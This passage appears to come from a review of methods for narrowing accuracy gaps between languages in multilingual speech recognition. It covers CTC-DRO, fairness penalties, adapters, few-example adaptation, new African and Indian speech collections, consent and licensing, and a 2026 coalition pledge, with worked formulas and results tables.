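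Keren and colleagues nevertheless chose the moderate setting for their final models. Uniform sampling did best on the New Testament readings, which dominate any average over languages, but did worse than the moderate setting on Common Voice, FLEURS and Babel. They gave up 2 points of accuracy in the languages with the least data for a model that works better on varied recordings.

Kuzmenko, Maximenko and colleagues (2026), in *GigaAM Multilingual*, found a clearer trade-off between languages. They fine-tuned a recogniser on English, Russian, Kazakh, Kyrgyz and Uzbek, with about 26,700 hours of English and 585 of Uzbek. Giving each language an equal share of training lowered the word error rate (WER) for Uzbek on FLEURS from 10.4% to 7.0%, but raised it for English from 8.7% to 10.8%. The trade-off in pre-training was smaller. Raising the share of the language group that includes Kazakh, Kyrgyz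 and Uzbek from 8% to 25% lowered the average WER for Kyrgyz from 9.4% to 8.5%, but raised the rate for English from 14.4% to 15.4%.

Giving languages equal shares of the training data can still leave a poor mix of recordings within each language. Most of the Kazakh and Kyrgyz training audio was synthetic speech. When Kuzmenko and colleagues also controlled how often each type of recording appeared, the WER fell from 17.4% to 15.8% on spontaneous Kazakh and from 11.2% to 9.8% on spontaneous Kyrgyz. The WER for Uzbek, which had no synthetic speech, hardly changed.

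*Polyglot-Lion* (2026) repeats recordings to balance the data exactly across four languages of Singapore. This avoids having to choose an exponent but makes each pass through the data longer. Repetition adds no new words or voices, so a model can end up memorising a small collection.

All these methods set a language's share by how much data it has, which only roughly predicts how badly the model does on it. *Agentic Data Sampling Framework for Multilingual ASR via Linguistic-Aware Error-Driven Optimization* instead analyses the model's errors after each round of training and uses them to choose the next round's recordings. On twelve Common Voice languages, this gave a lower average error rate than random sampling with the same amount of training. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) also responds to the model's results, but it does so continuously and through the training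 loss, which is a misleading guide to performance with CTC decoders.

### How CTC computes a loss

A recogniser with a CTC decoder outputs a probability for every character at every time step, and for a "blank" that stands for no character. To turn a sequence of these outputs into text, the software merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks. Suppose a recording of "hi" has three time steps, and the model gives these probabilities:

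| Output | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| i | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| blank | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Five sequences collapse to "hi": *hhi*, *hii*, *–hi*, *h–i* and *hi–*, where the dash is a blank. The probability of each is the product of its three entries, and the five add up to 0.80. Nobody has to say at which step the *h* ends, because the sum covers every possibility. In general, for audio *X* with *D* time steps and a reference transcript *Y*,

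$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CTC}} = -\log \sum_{Z} \prod_{d=1}^{D} p(z_d \mid X)$$

where the sum runs over every sequence *Z* that collapses to *Y*. For "hi" the loss is −log 0.80, or about 0.23.

The loss usually grows with the length of the recording. Suppose the model gives the correct transcript of a five-second clip a probability of 10%, which is a loss of 2.3. If a ten-second clip consists of two stretches as clear as that one, its correct transcript gets a probability of about 1%, a loss of 4.6, although the model is no worse at transcribing it. This does little harm in ordinary training, but it matters when someone uses the loss to decide which language needs help.

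### Why group DRO picks the wrong languages

Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Group DRO tries to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest. It gives each group *g* a weight $q_g$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and trains the model on the weighted sum of the groups' losses. As training proceeds, it updates the weights:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp(\eta \mathcal{L}_g)}{\sum_{k} q_k \exp(\eta \mathcal{L}_k)}$$

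Here $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the group's current loss and η sets how fast the weights change. A group with a high loss gains weight, so the model trains harder on it, and its loss should fall until another group's loss is higher.

This works only if a high loss means poor recognition. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2026) found in *CTC-DRO* that group DRO gave extra weight to Spanish because of its long recordings, although Spanish was among the best-served languages. In one of their sets of six languages, the Spanish recordings averaged 11.1 seconds and the German and English ones about 5. Switching from ordinary training to group DRO raised the CER of MMS from 5.4% to 27.6% in German and from 11.1% to 27.0% in English, but only from 7.2% to 8.4% in Spanish. We would expect this pattern if the languages with short recordings had lost nearly all their weight.

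Besides length, noisy recordings or a script with thousands of characters can keep a language's loss high however long the model trains on it, so its weight keeps growing. If two languages have constant losses of 3 and 1 and start with equal weights, then with η = 0.001 the first has 88% of the weight after 1,000 updates and 99.8% after 3,000. As the weights approach 1 and 0, the model stops learning the second language.

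### Two changes to group DRO

CTC-DRO first makes the losses more comparable. Each batch of training recordings comes from a single language and totals about 50 seconds, so it might hold four long Spanish recordings or ten short English ones. CTC-DRO adds up the losses within each batch instead of averaging them, and updates the weights only after processing at least one batch from every language.

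Dividing each recording's loss by its length, a seemingly simpler fix, failed when Bartelds and colleagues tried it with group DRO. MMS's worst-language error on one set was 60.8% with ordinary training. It rose to 91.5% when they divided the loss by the number of time steps, and to 170.7% when they divided by transcript length. They argue that the division also shrinks the effect of long recordings on the model, and that these recordings contain the most information. Using the divided loss only to set the group weights, and training on the ordinary loss, would avoid that side effect, but they don't report trying this.

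The second change slows the growth of weights that are already large:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp\left(\eta \frac{\mathcal{L}_g}{q_g + \alpha}\right)}{\sum_{k} q_k \exp\left(\eta \frac{\mathcal{L}_k}{q_k + \alpha}\right)}$$

The weights stop moving when $\mathcal{L}_g/(q_g + \alpha)$ is the same for every language. With losses of 3 and 1 and α = 0.1, this means

$$\frac{3}{q_1 + 0.1} = \frac{1}{q_2 + 0.1}, \qquad q_1 + q_2 = 1$$

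which gives weights of 0.80 and 0.20. The harder language gets four times the weight of the easier one, but the model keeps learning both.

This works only if the smoothing number α is small. In the same example, with α at 0.5 or more, the weights would drift to 1 and 0, as they do under group DRO. Real losses change during training, so the weights may never reach those values. In a run with α = 0.1 on the set that includes Spanish, German and English, only the weights for German and English ever fell below 0.1, and both languages had low error rates.

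### Results on five sets of languages

Bartelds and colleagues drew five sets of six languages from ML-SUPERB 2.0, each with two languages that were very hard for earlier models, two that were very easy and two in between. They fine-tuned two pre-trained models, MMS and XLS-R, on one hour of speech per language, then repeated the test for the first two sets with all the training speech in the benchmark. The baseline also used the duration-matched batches, so comparing it with CTC-DRO isolates the effect of the weights.

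| Set and model | Worst language at baseline | Worst CER, baseline | Worst CER, group DRO | Worst CER, CTC-DRO | Mean CER, baseline | Mean CER, CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, MMS | Min Nan | 60.8% | 86.6% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 22.9% |
| 1, XLS-R | Mandarin | 64.9% | 78.4% | 57.6% | 25.2% | 22.5% |
| 2, MMS | Cantonese | 49.4% | 55.5% | 44.4% | 15.8% | 15.0% |
| 2, XLS-R | Cantonese | 68.8% | 58.8% | 45.0% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
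| 3, MMS | Korean | 34.2% | 34.0% | 31.3% | 16.1% | 15.3% |
| 3, XLS-R | Khmer | 33.2% | 38.0% | 32.2% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| 4, MMS | Sindhi | 24.0% | 21.8% | 18.4% | 14.4% | 12.9% |
| 4, XLS-R | Urdu | 29.7% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 14.6% | 13.7% |
| 5, MMS | Japanese | 90.0% | 62.2% | 57.5% | 26.0% | 24.3% |
| 5, XLS-R | Japanese | 114.8% | 92.9% | 71.5% | 29.9% | 23.8% |
| 1, MMS, more data | Min Nan | 67.5% | 96.3% | 62.8% | 25.6% | 22.8% |
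| 1, XLS-R, more data | Mandarin | 92.1% | 90.8% | 67.5% | 35.6% | 26.9% |
| 2, MMS, more data | Cantonese | 66.9% | 105.4% | 48.1% | 19.5% | 16.4% |
| 2, XLS-R, more data | Cantonese | 97.2% | 102.9% | 51.4% | 28.0% | 18.8% |

CTC-DRO had a lower worst-language error than the baseline in all 14 rows, and a lower mean error in 13. Group DRO raised the worst-language error in half of the rows and the mean error in all 14. CTC-DRO took 1% to 2% more training time than the baseline.

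The largest relative reductions, 47.1% in the worst-language error and 32.9% in the mean, both come from the last row. The baseline there got nearly every Cantonese character wrong, which left a lot of room for improvement, and CTC-DRO still got half of them wrong. The median relative reduction in the worst-language error across the 14 rows is about 21%.

In eight rows, the worst language at baseline is Mandarin, Cantonese or Japanese, so "worst" partly reflects the size of their characters. On set 4, where all the languages put spaces between words, the researchers also scored the models by WER. The worst-language WER fell from 65.9% to 51.2% with MMS and from 74.0% to 65.3% with XLS-R, though XLS-R's mean WER rose slightly.

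Both changes to group DRO turned out to be necessary. Bartelds and colleagues removed each in turn on set 5, where the full method had helped most with one hour of speech per language:

| Version | Worst CER, MMS | Mean CER, MMS | Worst CER, XLS-R | Mean CER, XLS-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.0% | 26.0% | 114.8% | 29.9% |
| Full CTC-DRO | 57.5% | 24.3% | 71.5% | 23.8% |
| Without duration matching | 84.6% | 29.5% | 115.2% | 50.6% |
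| Without smoothing | 102.1% | 97.9% | 194.2% | 61.4% |

### Which languages got worse?

With one hour of training speech per language, CTC-DRO raised the error rate in 34 of the 60 combinations of language and model. Most increases were small. The largest were in set 5 with MMS, where Hebrew went from 30.2% to 39.2%, German from 5.4% to 10.9% and English from 11.1% to 15.4%. The mean for the set still fell because Japanese improved by 32.5 points, but the mean of the other five languages rose from 13.2% to 17.6%.

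Bartelds and colleagues report that the method didn't significantly harm the best-served language in each set, whose CER averaged 3.0% before and 3.7% after (p = 0.19). That comparison can't detect harm to languages in the middle, such as Hebrew. In the four tests with more data, however, only 6 of 24 error rates rose, none by more than 1.2 points, so the harm to other languages may shrink with more training data.

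When the researchers expanded the test from 6 languages to 18 and used all the available training data, CTC-DRO lowered XLS-R's worst-language error rate from 95.5% to 72.9% but raised the error rate in 13 of the 18 languages. The rate rose from 7.5% to 26.4% for Swati, a Bantu language of southern Africa, and from 9.4% to 21.1% for Guarani, an Indigenous language of South America. Neither language is rich in data, but the model had been doing well on both, and CTC-DRO gives less weight to languages with a low loss, whatever their resources. When XLS-R was trained on one hour of data per language, CTC-DRO raised Khmer's error rate from 67.7% to 86.2%, which made it the new worst language.

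Under the maximin rule, only the worst-served language matters, so all of these are improvements. A developer who wants to help low-resource languages in general could reasonably disagree.

### How reliable are the gains?

Some of the gains could be due to chance. Bartelds and colleagues trained the models for sets 1 and 3 four times each, from different random starting points. On set 1, CTC-DRO lowered XLS-R's worst-language error in all four runs, from an average of 76.4% to 58.6%. On set 3, it beat the baseline in only two of four runs with each model, and with XLS-R its average was 1.5 points worse. XLS-R's baseline error on set 1 had a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, so an improvement measured from a single run can be far too large or too small. The researchers expect the larger gains on the other sets to hold up, but they didn't repeat those runs.

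CTC-DRO was also tuned more than the baseline. The researchers tried six combinations of η and α for each set and kept the version that most improved results for the worst-performing language on a separate development set. For the baseline, they tuned only the learning rate. The choice of η and α matters a great deal. With XLS-R on set 2 and the same η, the development CER for Cantonese was 45.2% with α = 0.5 and 94.1% with α = 0.1. A fairer comparison would try as many versions of the baseline and also choose the one that does best on its worst language.

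The most practical open question is whether CTC-DRO would still narrow the gaps between languages with much more training data. The tests used an hour of training speech per language, far less than the large public systems use for most languages. They also used only ten minutes of test speech, which is about 50 recordings if each lasts 12 seconds. Bartelds and colleagues correctly point out that gaps persist in models trained on much more data, but that doesn't show that CTC-DRO would narrow them. The tests also don't show how the method performs with hundreds of languages, on spontaneous speech, or in pre-training. In the results so far, adding data reduced the harm to other languages, while adding languages increased it.

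The method also needs someone to define the groups. If the group is "Spanish", speakers of a badly served dialect of Spanish get no extra weight. For cases where labels are missing, Lin and colleagues describe software that sorts recordings into clusters by sound and treats each cluster as a group.

### Adding a fairness term to the loss

Gao took a different approach in 2021, adding a penalty for unequal losses to the ordinary one. For two languages with average losses $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$, the penalty is

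$$\frac{|\ell_a - \ell_b|}{2} + \frac{\ell_a + \ell_b}{2} = \max(\ell_a, \ell_b)$$

The first part alone would reward levelling down. If two languages had losses of 3 and 1, the model could reduce this part from 1 to 0 by raising the lower loss to 3. Adding the second part removes that incentive, because the two parts still total 3 as the lower loss rises from 1 to 3. Gao sums the penalty over all pairs of languages and multiplies the sum by a number λ. In a set of 14 languages, the highest loss therefore counts 13 times in the penalty, and the lowest does not count at all.

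These weights depend on rank, so no language can receive all the weight, unlike under group DRO. But the ranks come from the average loss per recording, which Gao didn't adjust for length, so a language with long recordings can still receive more weight than it needs.

Gao tested the penalty on 14 languages, scoring phonetic symbols instead of letters, and on seven varieties of English, scoring characters.

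| Test | λ | Best-served group | Worst-served group | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 languages | 0 | 10.9% | 51.2% | 31.8% | 14.3 points |
| 14 languages | 0.1 | 10.6% | 52.2% | 30.6% | 13.4 points |
| 7 English varieties | 0 | 14.2% | 52.8% | 30.1% | 15.0 points |
| 7 English varieties | 0.001 | 10.9% | 51.4% | 26.3% | 14.9 points |
| 7 English varieties | 1 | 18.2% | 53.7% | 31.7% | 13.4 points |

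In the multilingual test, error rates fell for nine languages, including Vietnamese, which had the highest at 51.2% and dropped to 47.0%. Javanese rose from 49.1% to 52.2% and became the worst. The penalty therefore helped most of the badly served languages and reduced the spread, but the highest error rate rose by one percentage point.

The English results are less encouraging. At λ = 1, where the spread was smallest, both the best- and the worst-served groups had higher error rates than without the penalty. The formula no longer rewards the model for getting worse at easy groups, but that can still happen as a side effect. At λ = 0.001 all seven groups improved by more than so small a penalty seems likely to explain, especially since the mean at λ = 0.01 was worse than the baseline. Much of the improvement may come from differences between training runs. The worst-served group, Indian English,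 also consisted of only one speaker.

### Fairness-based fine-tuning

Researchers have also used group DRO to fine-tune Whisper and SeamlessM4T, which don't use CTC. In *On Mitigating Performance Disparities in Multilingual Speech Recognition*, Swain, van Zee and Søgaard (2024) fine-tuned a separate version of Whisper for each of 16 European languages, with men and women as the groups. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an average WER of 9.9% for women and 10.5% for men. Group DRO narrowed the gap from 0.6 points to 0.2 by raising women's error rate to 10.3%, while men's stayed at 10.5%. A third version, which combined small add-on networks trained with different objectives, lowered the rates to 9.4% for women and 10.0% for men, but left the gap at 0.6 points.

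Accented English is a harder test because it has more groups and larger gaps. In *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025) used 40 hours of conversation in 26 accents. Besides group DRO, they tried spectral decoupling, which discourages overconfident predictions, and invariant risk minimisation, which favours patterns that hold in every group. They also tried adding all three to the ordinary loss. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest WER for any accent.

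| Fine-tuning | WER, Whisper large | Gap, Whisper large | WER, SeamlessM4T large | Gap, SeamlessM4T large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 114.0 points | 65.3% | 52.7 points |
| Ordinary | 26.7% | 30.1 points | 29.4% | 43.3 points |
| Group DRO | 33.3% | 37.6 points | 28.1% | 36.0 points |
| Spectral decoupling | 35.7% | 31.5 points | 26.3% | 28.5 points |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 38.3% | 53.2 points | 32.8% | 48.6 points |
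| Combined | 24.1% | 30.8 points | 27.1% | 37.6 points |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on accented speech. For Whisper, that alone cut the average WER by more than half and the gap by almost three quarters, while group DRO on its own did worse on both measures. The combined objective lowered the average by a further 2.6 points but left the gap slightly wider. Swain and colleagues report that it improved Whisper's results in every accent, including the worst served.

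For SeamlessM4T, the combined objective reduced both the average error and the gap compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but spectral decoupling alone reduced both further. The combined objective generally improved accuracy, but not for Urdu and Indian English accents, which the researchers suspect is because these accents were scarce in pre-training. No single objective was best for both models. With 40 hours of speech divided among 26 accents, a few speakers could also determine which accent scores best or worst.

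### Rewarding whole transcripts

Reinforcement learning avoids the dependence on length because it can reward a low error rate directly. *Group Relative Policy Optimisation Improves Multilingual Speech Recognition in Low-Resource Languages* (Hu, Ouma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Whisper large-v3 in 51 African languages, after ordinary fine-tuning. The model produces ten transcripts of each recording, and each transcript's reward is minus its CER, with the CER capped at 100%. Training then makes the transcripts that score above the average of the ten more likely, and the others less likely. The "group" in the method's name is this set of ten transcripts, so the method does not deliberately favour any language.

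Languages with less training data still tended to gain more (the correlation between improvement and the logarithm of training hours was −0.41), and 35 of 40 languages improved. But the overall gain was small. On recordings with heavy street noise added, the average WER fell from 42.8% to 42.0% and the CER from 17.8% to 16.8%. Another round of ordinary training on the same recordings raised the WER to 47.9%, so the improvement came from the reward rather than the additional training. Most of the gain in WER came from stopping repetition loops.

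Hu and colleagues found that training on few recordings per step tended to improve one language at the expense of others, so they used 64 recordings from many languages in each step. The model also learns nothing from a recording if all ten transcripts are equally bad, so the method can help with languages that the model sometimes gets right but offers little for those it can't yet transcribe at all.

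## Do shared models, few-example adaptation and new recordings help?

Shared models, few-example adaptation and new recordings all help on average, but not always in the languages with the most errors. Sharing part of a model within language families lowered error rates in most of the families tested, but widened the gap between Indo-European and other languages. Ten transcribed examples can nearly halve the error rate in a language that a model never learned to transcribe. Fine-tuning on a single language can lower it further, but requires recording and transcribing several hours of speech.

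### One connector for each family

Developers can build a recogniser cheaply by joining two existing models, a speech encoder and a text model, with a small "connector" that converts the output of one into input for the other. Zhang, Shekhar and Mouratidis (2026), in *Language Family Matters*, used the encoder of Whisper large-v3 and Google's text model Gemma 2. They froze both and trained only the connector, which computes

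$$W_2 \, \mathrm{GELU}\left(W_1 [h_1; \ldots; h_K]\right)$$

where $h_1$ to $h_K$ are consecutive vectors from the encoder, joined end to end, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights that training adjusts, and GELU is a function that keeps large positive values and suppresses negative ones.

The researchers trained a separate connector for each of 39 languages, then one for each of ten groups of related languages, then a single one for all 39. Four of the groups are families, and the other six are branches of Indo-European. Each language had 6 to 14 hours of training speech from FLEURS. The table gives word error rates (WERs) on FLEURS.

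| Group | One connector per language | One per group | One for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 12.8% | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Germanic | 17.3% | 14.2% | 15.4% |
| Slavic | 25.1% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| Baltic | 31.2% | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Indo-Iranian | 39.4% | 29.6% | 50.4% |
| Celtic | 53.6% | 53.1% | 63.3% |
| Turkic | 26.3% | 24.6% | 29.4% |
| Dravidian | 27.2% | 28.3% | 39.4% |
| Afro-Asiatic | 44.8% | 46.7% | 55.0% |
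| Niger-Congo | 46.3% | 48.1% | 61.0% |

Group connectors lowered the average error rate across the ten language groups from 32.4% to 30.4%. All six Indo-European branches improved, but three of the four other families got worse. The average gap between the Indo-European branches and the other families grew from 6.2 to 10.8 percentage points.

The gap between the best and worst results, measured by language instead of by group, narrowed from 77 points to 65. It narrowed because Urdu's WER fell from 85.5% with its own connector to 33.7% with the Indo-Iranian one. Urdu also accounts for the whole Indo-Iranian gain, since the average WER for Bengali, Hindi, Persian and Punjabi rose slightly, from 24.3% to 24.9%. Urdu's own connector did almost as badly with a second text model, Salamandra, so its high WER was probably not due to one unlucky training run. Zhang and colleagues found that extreme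 error rates in their study came mainly from repetition and overlong output. Group connectors may therefore help mostly by preventing such failures.

The researchers conclude that relatedness matters more than the amount of data, because the connector for all 39 languages had the most training speech but did worse than the group connectors in every group. But it also had to handle far more languages, which could explain the result even if relatedness had no effect. Training connectors on random groups of unrelated languages, with as many languages and hours as the real groups, would distinguish between the two explanations.

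Zhang and colleagues suggest that sharing fails when a family's languages differ too much in sound or script. Script can't be the reason in Niger-Congo, because Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba all use the Latin alphabet. Swahili, which has no tones, lost the most from sharing a connector with the other two, which are tonal. The shared Niger-Congo connector was also less adaptable. When trained on FLEURS and tested on Common Voice, it had a WER of 89.5%, compared with 69.0% for the separate connectors.

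### An adapter for each language

MMS takes the opposite approach and gives each language some weights of its own. Keren and colleagues describe how this works. After fine-tuning the shared model on all languages, Pratap and colleagues added a small network called an adapter to every layer of the encoder, along with a new output layer for the language's characters. They then trained these additions on that language's recordings. An adapter changes a vector *h* to

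$$h + W_{\mathrm{up}} \, \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{down}} \, \mathrm{LN}(h)\right)$$

where LN rescales the vector, $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ shrinks it to fewer numbers, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ restores the original size. In an encoder with 48 layers and vectors of 1,280 numbers, shrinking each vector to 16 numbers would take about 2 million weights per language, or 0.2% of a billion-parameter model.

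Unlike upsampling and CTC-DRO, training one language's adapter can't reduce accuracy in another language, because the shared weights don't change. But someone has to choose the right adapter before transcription starts, and each adapter learns only from its own language's recordings.

MMS had an average character error rate (CER) of 6.3% on the 102 languages of FLEURS, with adapters and with text models that favour likely word sequences. The largest Omnilingual model, which has almost eight times as many parameters, got 6.2% without either. The comparison doesn't show how much the adapters contributed, because the two systems also differ in training data and decoder.

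Adapters can also add a language to a finished model. In *WAXAL*, Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Dagbani and Ikposo, two West African languages that MMS didn't support. The WER was still 47.5% for Dagbani and 75.7% for Ikposo.

An adapter can fit its training recordings too closely. MMS's original adapters were trained on FLEURS, which consists of read sentences. Replacing them with adapters trained on spontaneous speech raised the average WER on FLEURS from 36.5% to 42.4% in six African languages. But on Common Voice, which the original adapters were not trained on, the new ones did better in Amharic and Oromo, the only two languages that allow a comparison.

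### Ten examples and no training

Adapters and connectors need training, but one version of Omnilingual ASR can attempt a new language from a few transcribed recordings, which the user supplies along with the speech to transcribe. To teach the model to use these examples, Keren and colleagues built each training item from several recordings in one language with their transcripts, followed by one more recording whose transcript the model had to predict. Because the training covered many languages, the model could learn to pick up spelling conventions from the examples instead of only memorising those of each language.

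The researchers tested this on 32 languages that they had left out of transcription training. Without examples, the CER was 26.3% for a model with a CTC decoder and 31.0% for one with a transformer decoder. The example-based model had a CER of 17.6% with five examples and 14.4% with ten, the most they tried. The CER with ten examples was 45% lower than that of the better model without examples.

A CER of 14.4% is still high. If errors didn't cluster, about 54% of five-letter words would contain one, and even with clustering most people would have to correct such a transcript heavily before sending it to anyone.

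The figure may also be optimistic for a language that is entirely new to the model. Half of the 32 languages, including German, had plenty of data, and the model's pre-training probably included many of them. The examples came from the same collection as the test recording, so they often matched its recording conditions and sometimes its speaker. A village association that supplies ten clips from one phone and then transcribes a radio archive wouldn't have that advantage.

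The choice of examples makes some difference. In a second test, with 32 other languages and five examples, the CER on New Testament readings was 17.9% with randomly chosen clips and 15.9% with clips whose meaning resembled that of the target recording. The gain was only about one point on FLEURS and Common Voice, where choosing clips by sound alone hardly helped. The software that measures similarity of meaning also has to support the language, which it usually won't if no recogniser does.

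The researchers also used the target recording itself, with its correct transcript, for all five examples. The model still got 11.6% of characters wrong on the New Testament readings and 16.4% on FLEURS. So it uses its examples only partly, and better examples alone are unlikely to bring the error rate close to zero. A different way of training the model to copy from its examples might help more.

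Using examples also reduced accuracy in languages the model already supported. With ten examples, the CER on spontaneous speech was 23.2%, against 20.3% for the ordinary model. Keren and colleagues released the two versions separately, so speakers of supported languages can use the ordinary one.

### Fine-tuning for one language

Communities with five to ten hours of transcribed speech have a stronger option, which is to fine-tune a model for their own language. Keren and colleagues did this for 11 such languages, using Omnilingual models with CTC decoders. The best error rates for these languages were given earlier. The table compares the smallest fine-tuned models, which have about 300 million parameters, with shared models that were not specialised in this way.

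| Language | CER, small shared model | CER, small model after fine-tuning | CER, largest shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puno Quechua | 4.5% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Upper Sorbian | 10.4% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| Dhivehi | 19.2% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Aja | 22.0% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | 23.7% | 16.4% | 26.8% |
| Igo | 44.3% | 18.8% | 24.3% |
| Eloyi | 33.5% | 32.5% | 38.9% |
| Mean of all 11 | 20.0% | 10.3% | 11.7% |

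Fine-tuning halved the small model's average error rate, bringing it below that of a model about 20 times its size. The small model can also run offline on a cheap device, which matters where internet coverage is poor.

The gains were uneven, with errors falling by almost three quarters in Upper Sorbian and by 3% in Eloyi. The gap between the highest and lowest error rates narrowed from 39.8 points to 30.8, but the highest rate rose from 10 times the lowest to 19 times. If a language has only a few hours of recordings and they are inconsistent or noisy, more intensive training on them may not help much, though nobody has tested whether this explains Eloyi's small improvement.

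Part of the benefit came from learning to transcribe other languages. When the small models started from pre-trained encoders that had never learned transcription, the average CER was 12.6% instead of 10.3%, even with six times as many training steps. In a model with 3 billion parameters, however, starting from the pre-trained encoder generally worked better. The number of training steps also differed there, so it isn't clear whether a large model gains less from multilingual transcription or just needed longer to adapt.

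### Recording new speech

Fine-tuning depends on recordings that most languages lack. Several large projects are now making them, and they divide their effort very differently.

| Collection | Languages | Transcribed hours | Average per language | How people were recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swivuriso, South Africa | 7 | 3,000 | 429 hours | Reading aloud and answering questions |
| WAXAL, sub-Saharan Africa | 19 | 2,340 | 123 hours | Describing pictures |
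| Common Voice, through a fund for new languages | 177 | 1,940 | 11 hours | As volunteers |
| Omnilingual ASR Corpus | 348 | 3,350 | 10 hours | Answering open questions |

The hours for the last two cover only the portion that Keren and colleagues used for training.

*Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) describes the South African part of African Next Voices, a project that also works in Kenya, Nigeria and Mali. The project, supported by the Gates Foundation, aims to record tens of thousands of hours of speech in up to 20 of Africa's most widely spoken languages. A Kenyan collection, *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), has about 3,000 hours of speech in five languages from 4,677 people. Of this speech, 78% is unscripted, but transcribers had covered only 60% of the unscripted Dholuo portion. The largest plan is Project Vaani in India, for which Google is funding more than 150,000 hours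 of recordings from every district, according to *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026).

Relying on volunteers alone leaves large gaps in the recordings. Marivate and colleagues count just nine hours of speech from 28 people in the South African languages of Common Voice 21. The fund in the table, which Meta supported, helped more than 170 language communities join Common Voice, but 11 hours per language is still not much.

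Meta collected its own recordings through local organisations that recruited and paid native speakers, often in remote areas. Speakers could choose from more than 1,500 questions and stray from the topic. One began by imagining life as a bird and ended by describing the nesting habits of local species. A second contractor checked samples in 206 languages and found the wrong language label in 20 of them.

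### Consent and ownership

People in the South African project signed consent contracts and received payment, and the researchers removed personal details from the published data. The WAXAL participants agreed to a public release, and the African universities and organisations that ran the recording kept ownership. Mahelona and colleagues objected that OpenAI had taken Māori recordings for Whisper without such an agreement.

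However, ownership and consent don't give a community much control after publication. Both collections have a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use the recordings commercially, as long as they credit the source. A foreign company can sell a recogniser trained on them without paying or asking the speakers. Marivate and colleagues acknowledge that standard open licences can undermine community ownership, even though they chose one themselves. As alternatives, they point to the Nwulite Obodo licence, which sets different terms for users inside and outside developing countries, and the Esethu licence, which puts the revenue into more data and local jobs. But such terms may discourage developers from including a language.

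Keren and colleagues note that payment can make people who need the money feel pressured to take part, though they saw no sign of this. Some communities may also prefer to contribute to a shared resource without pay.

### How much do the new recordings improve accuracy?

Marivate and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of Whisper large-v3 for each South African language. Its WER fell from 223% to 13% for Tswana and from 190% to 12% for Tsonga. Much of that drop came because the model stopped producing invented and repeated text.

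A separate test varied the amount of training speech. Averaged over the seven languages, the WER was 26.9% with 50 hours, 19.6% with 150 and 17.9% with 250. The model went through each set only once, so it also trained for longer on the larger sets, which may explain some of the gain. Even so, the second 100 hours added lowered the WER much less than the first, which is an argument for spreading a recording budget over more languages.

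Variety in the recordings seems to matter too. A model trained on an older South African collection of read speech had a WER of 14% on that collection but 71% on Swivuriso. When trained on Swivuriso instead, it had a WER of 24% on Swivuriso and 29% on the older collection. Swivuriso is also more than five times as large, which could explain some of its advantage.

Diack and colleagues fine-tuned three models separately for each of 19 African languages and tested them on people who weren't in the training data.

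| Model | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 122.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 3n | 98.1% | 43.4% |
| MMS | 51.2% | 42.3% |

The improvement for MMS is larger than it looks, because only the average after training includes Dagbani and Ikposo. On the 17 languages that MMS already supported, its WER fell to about 40.1%. The gains also carried over to other collections. On Common Voice recordings in four of the languages, Whisper's WER fell from 128.1% to 68.2%.

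Some transcripts kept much of the meaning even with four or five words in ten wrong. Diack and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate, from 0 to 1, how well the fine-tuned Gemma 3n preserved meaning, and the average was 0.74. Gemini's ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of native speakers of Akan and Amharic, the only two languages in which people checked them.

New recordings can't fix every fault in a model. After fine-tuning on Malagasy, Whisper still had a WER of 105.6%, because about 87% of its transcripts repeated words in a loop. Gemma 3n, fine-tuned on the same recordings, had a WER of 22.8%. In Amharic, fine-tuning stopped Whisper from writing in the wrong script, but more than half of its transcripts contained broken characters, since its tokeniser can split a letter into separate bytes. Changing the model would therefore have solved most of the problem in Malagasy, which someone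 with only Whisper's results might have blamed on too few recordings.

For languages new to Omnilingual ASR, adding the paid recordings and those from the Common Voice fund lowered the CER from 47.0% to 22.6%. The test speech came from the same collections, so the gain on other recordings is probably smaller.

### What did the 2026 commitment promise?

On 21 September 2026, 60 signatories announced a shared goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages current AI models serve poorly to use AI tools "in their own language and voice" within five years. The signatories include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Sarvam and AI4Bharat, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026).

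The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* lists four areas of work: open data, benchmarks, working tools, and safe use that protects privacy and consent. It commits no individual signatory to a specific sum of money, number of recordings or deadline. The signatories "intend to build a coalition" and plan to work out its governance over the following year. Pollard reports that a secretariat will track what each one commits to, so firmer promises may follow. The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), a signatory, wrote that scale "only matters if it's matched by follow-through" and called on developers to test their systems in low-resource languages.

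The goal also doesn't specify which languages to cover or how accurate a tool must be before someone counts as able to use it, so a recogniser that gets half the words wrong could qualify. Because the goal is a number of people, one language with 50 million speakers contributes as much as a thousand languages with 50,000 each. The signatories could reach most of their target while leaving out most of the world's languages. Publishing a list of languages with a maximum error rate for each would prevent this.

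### Costs, data and who can act

Upsampling and CTC-DRO are options for whoever trains the shared model, but people with fewer resources can use most of the methods below on an existing model.

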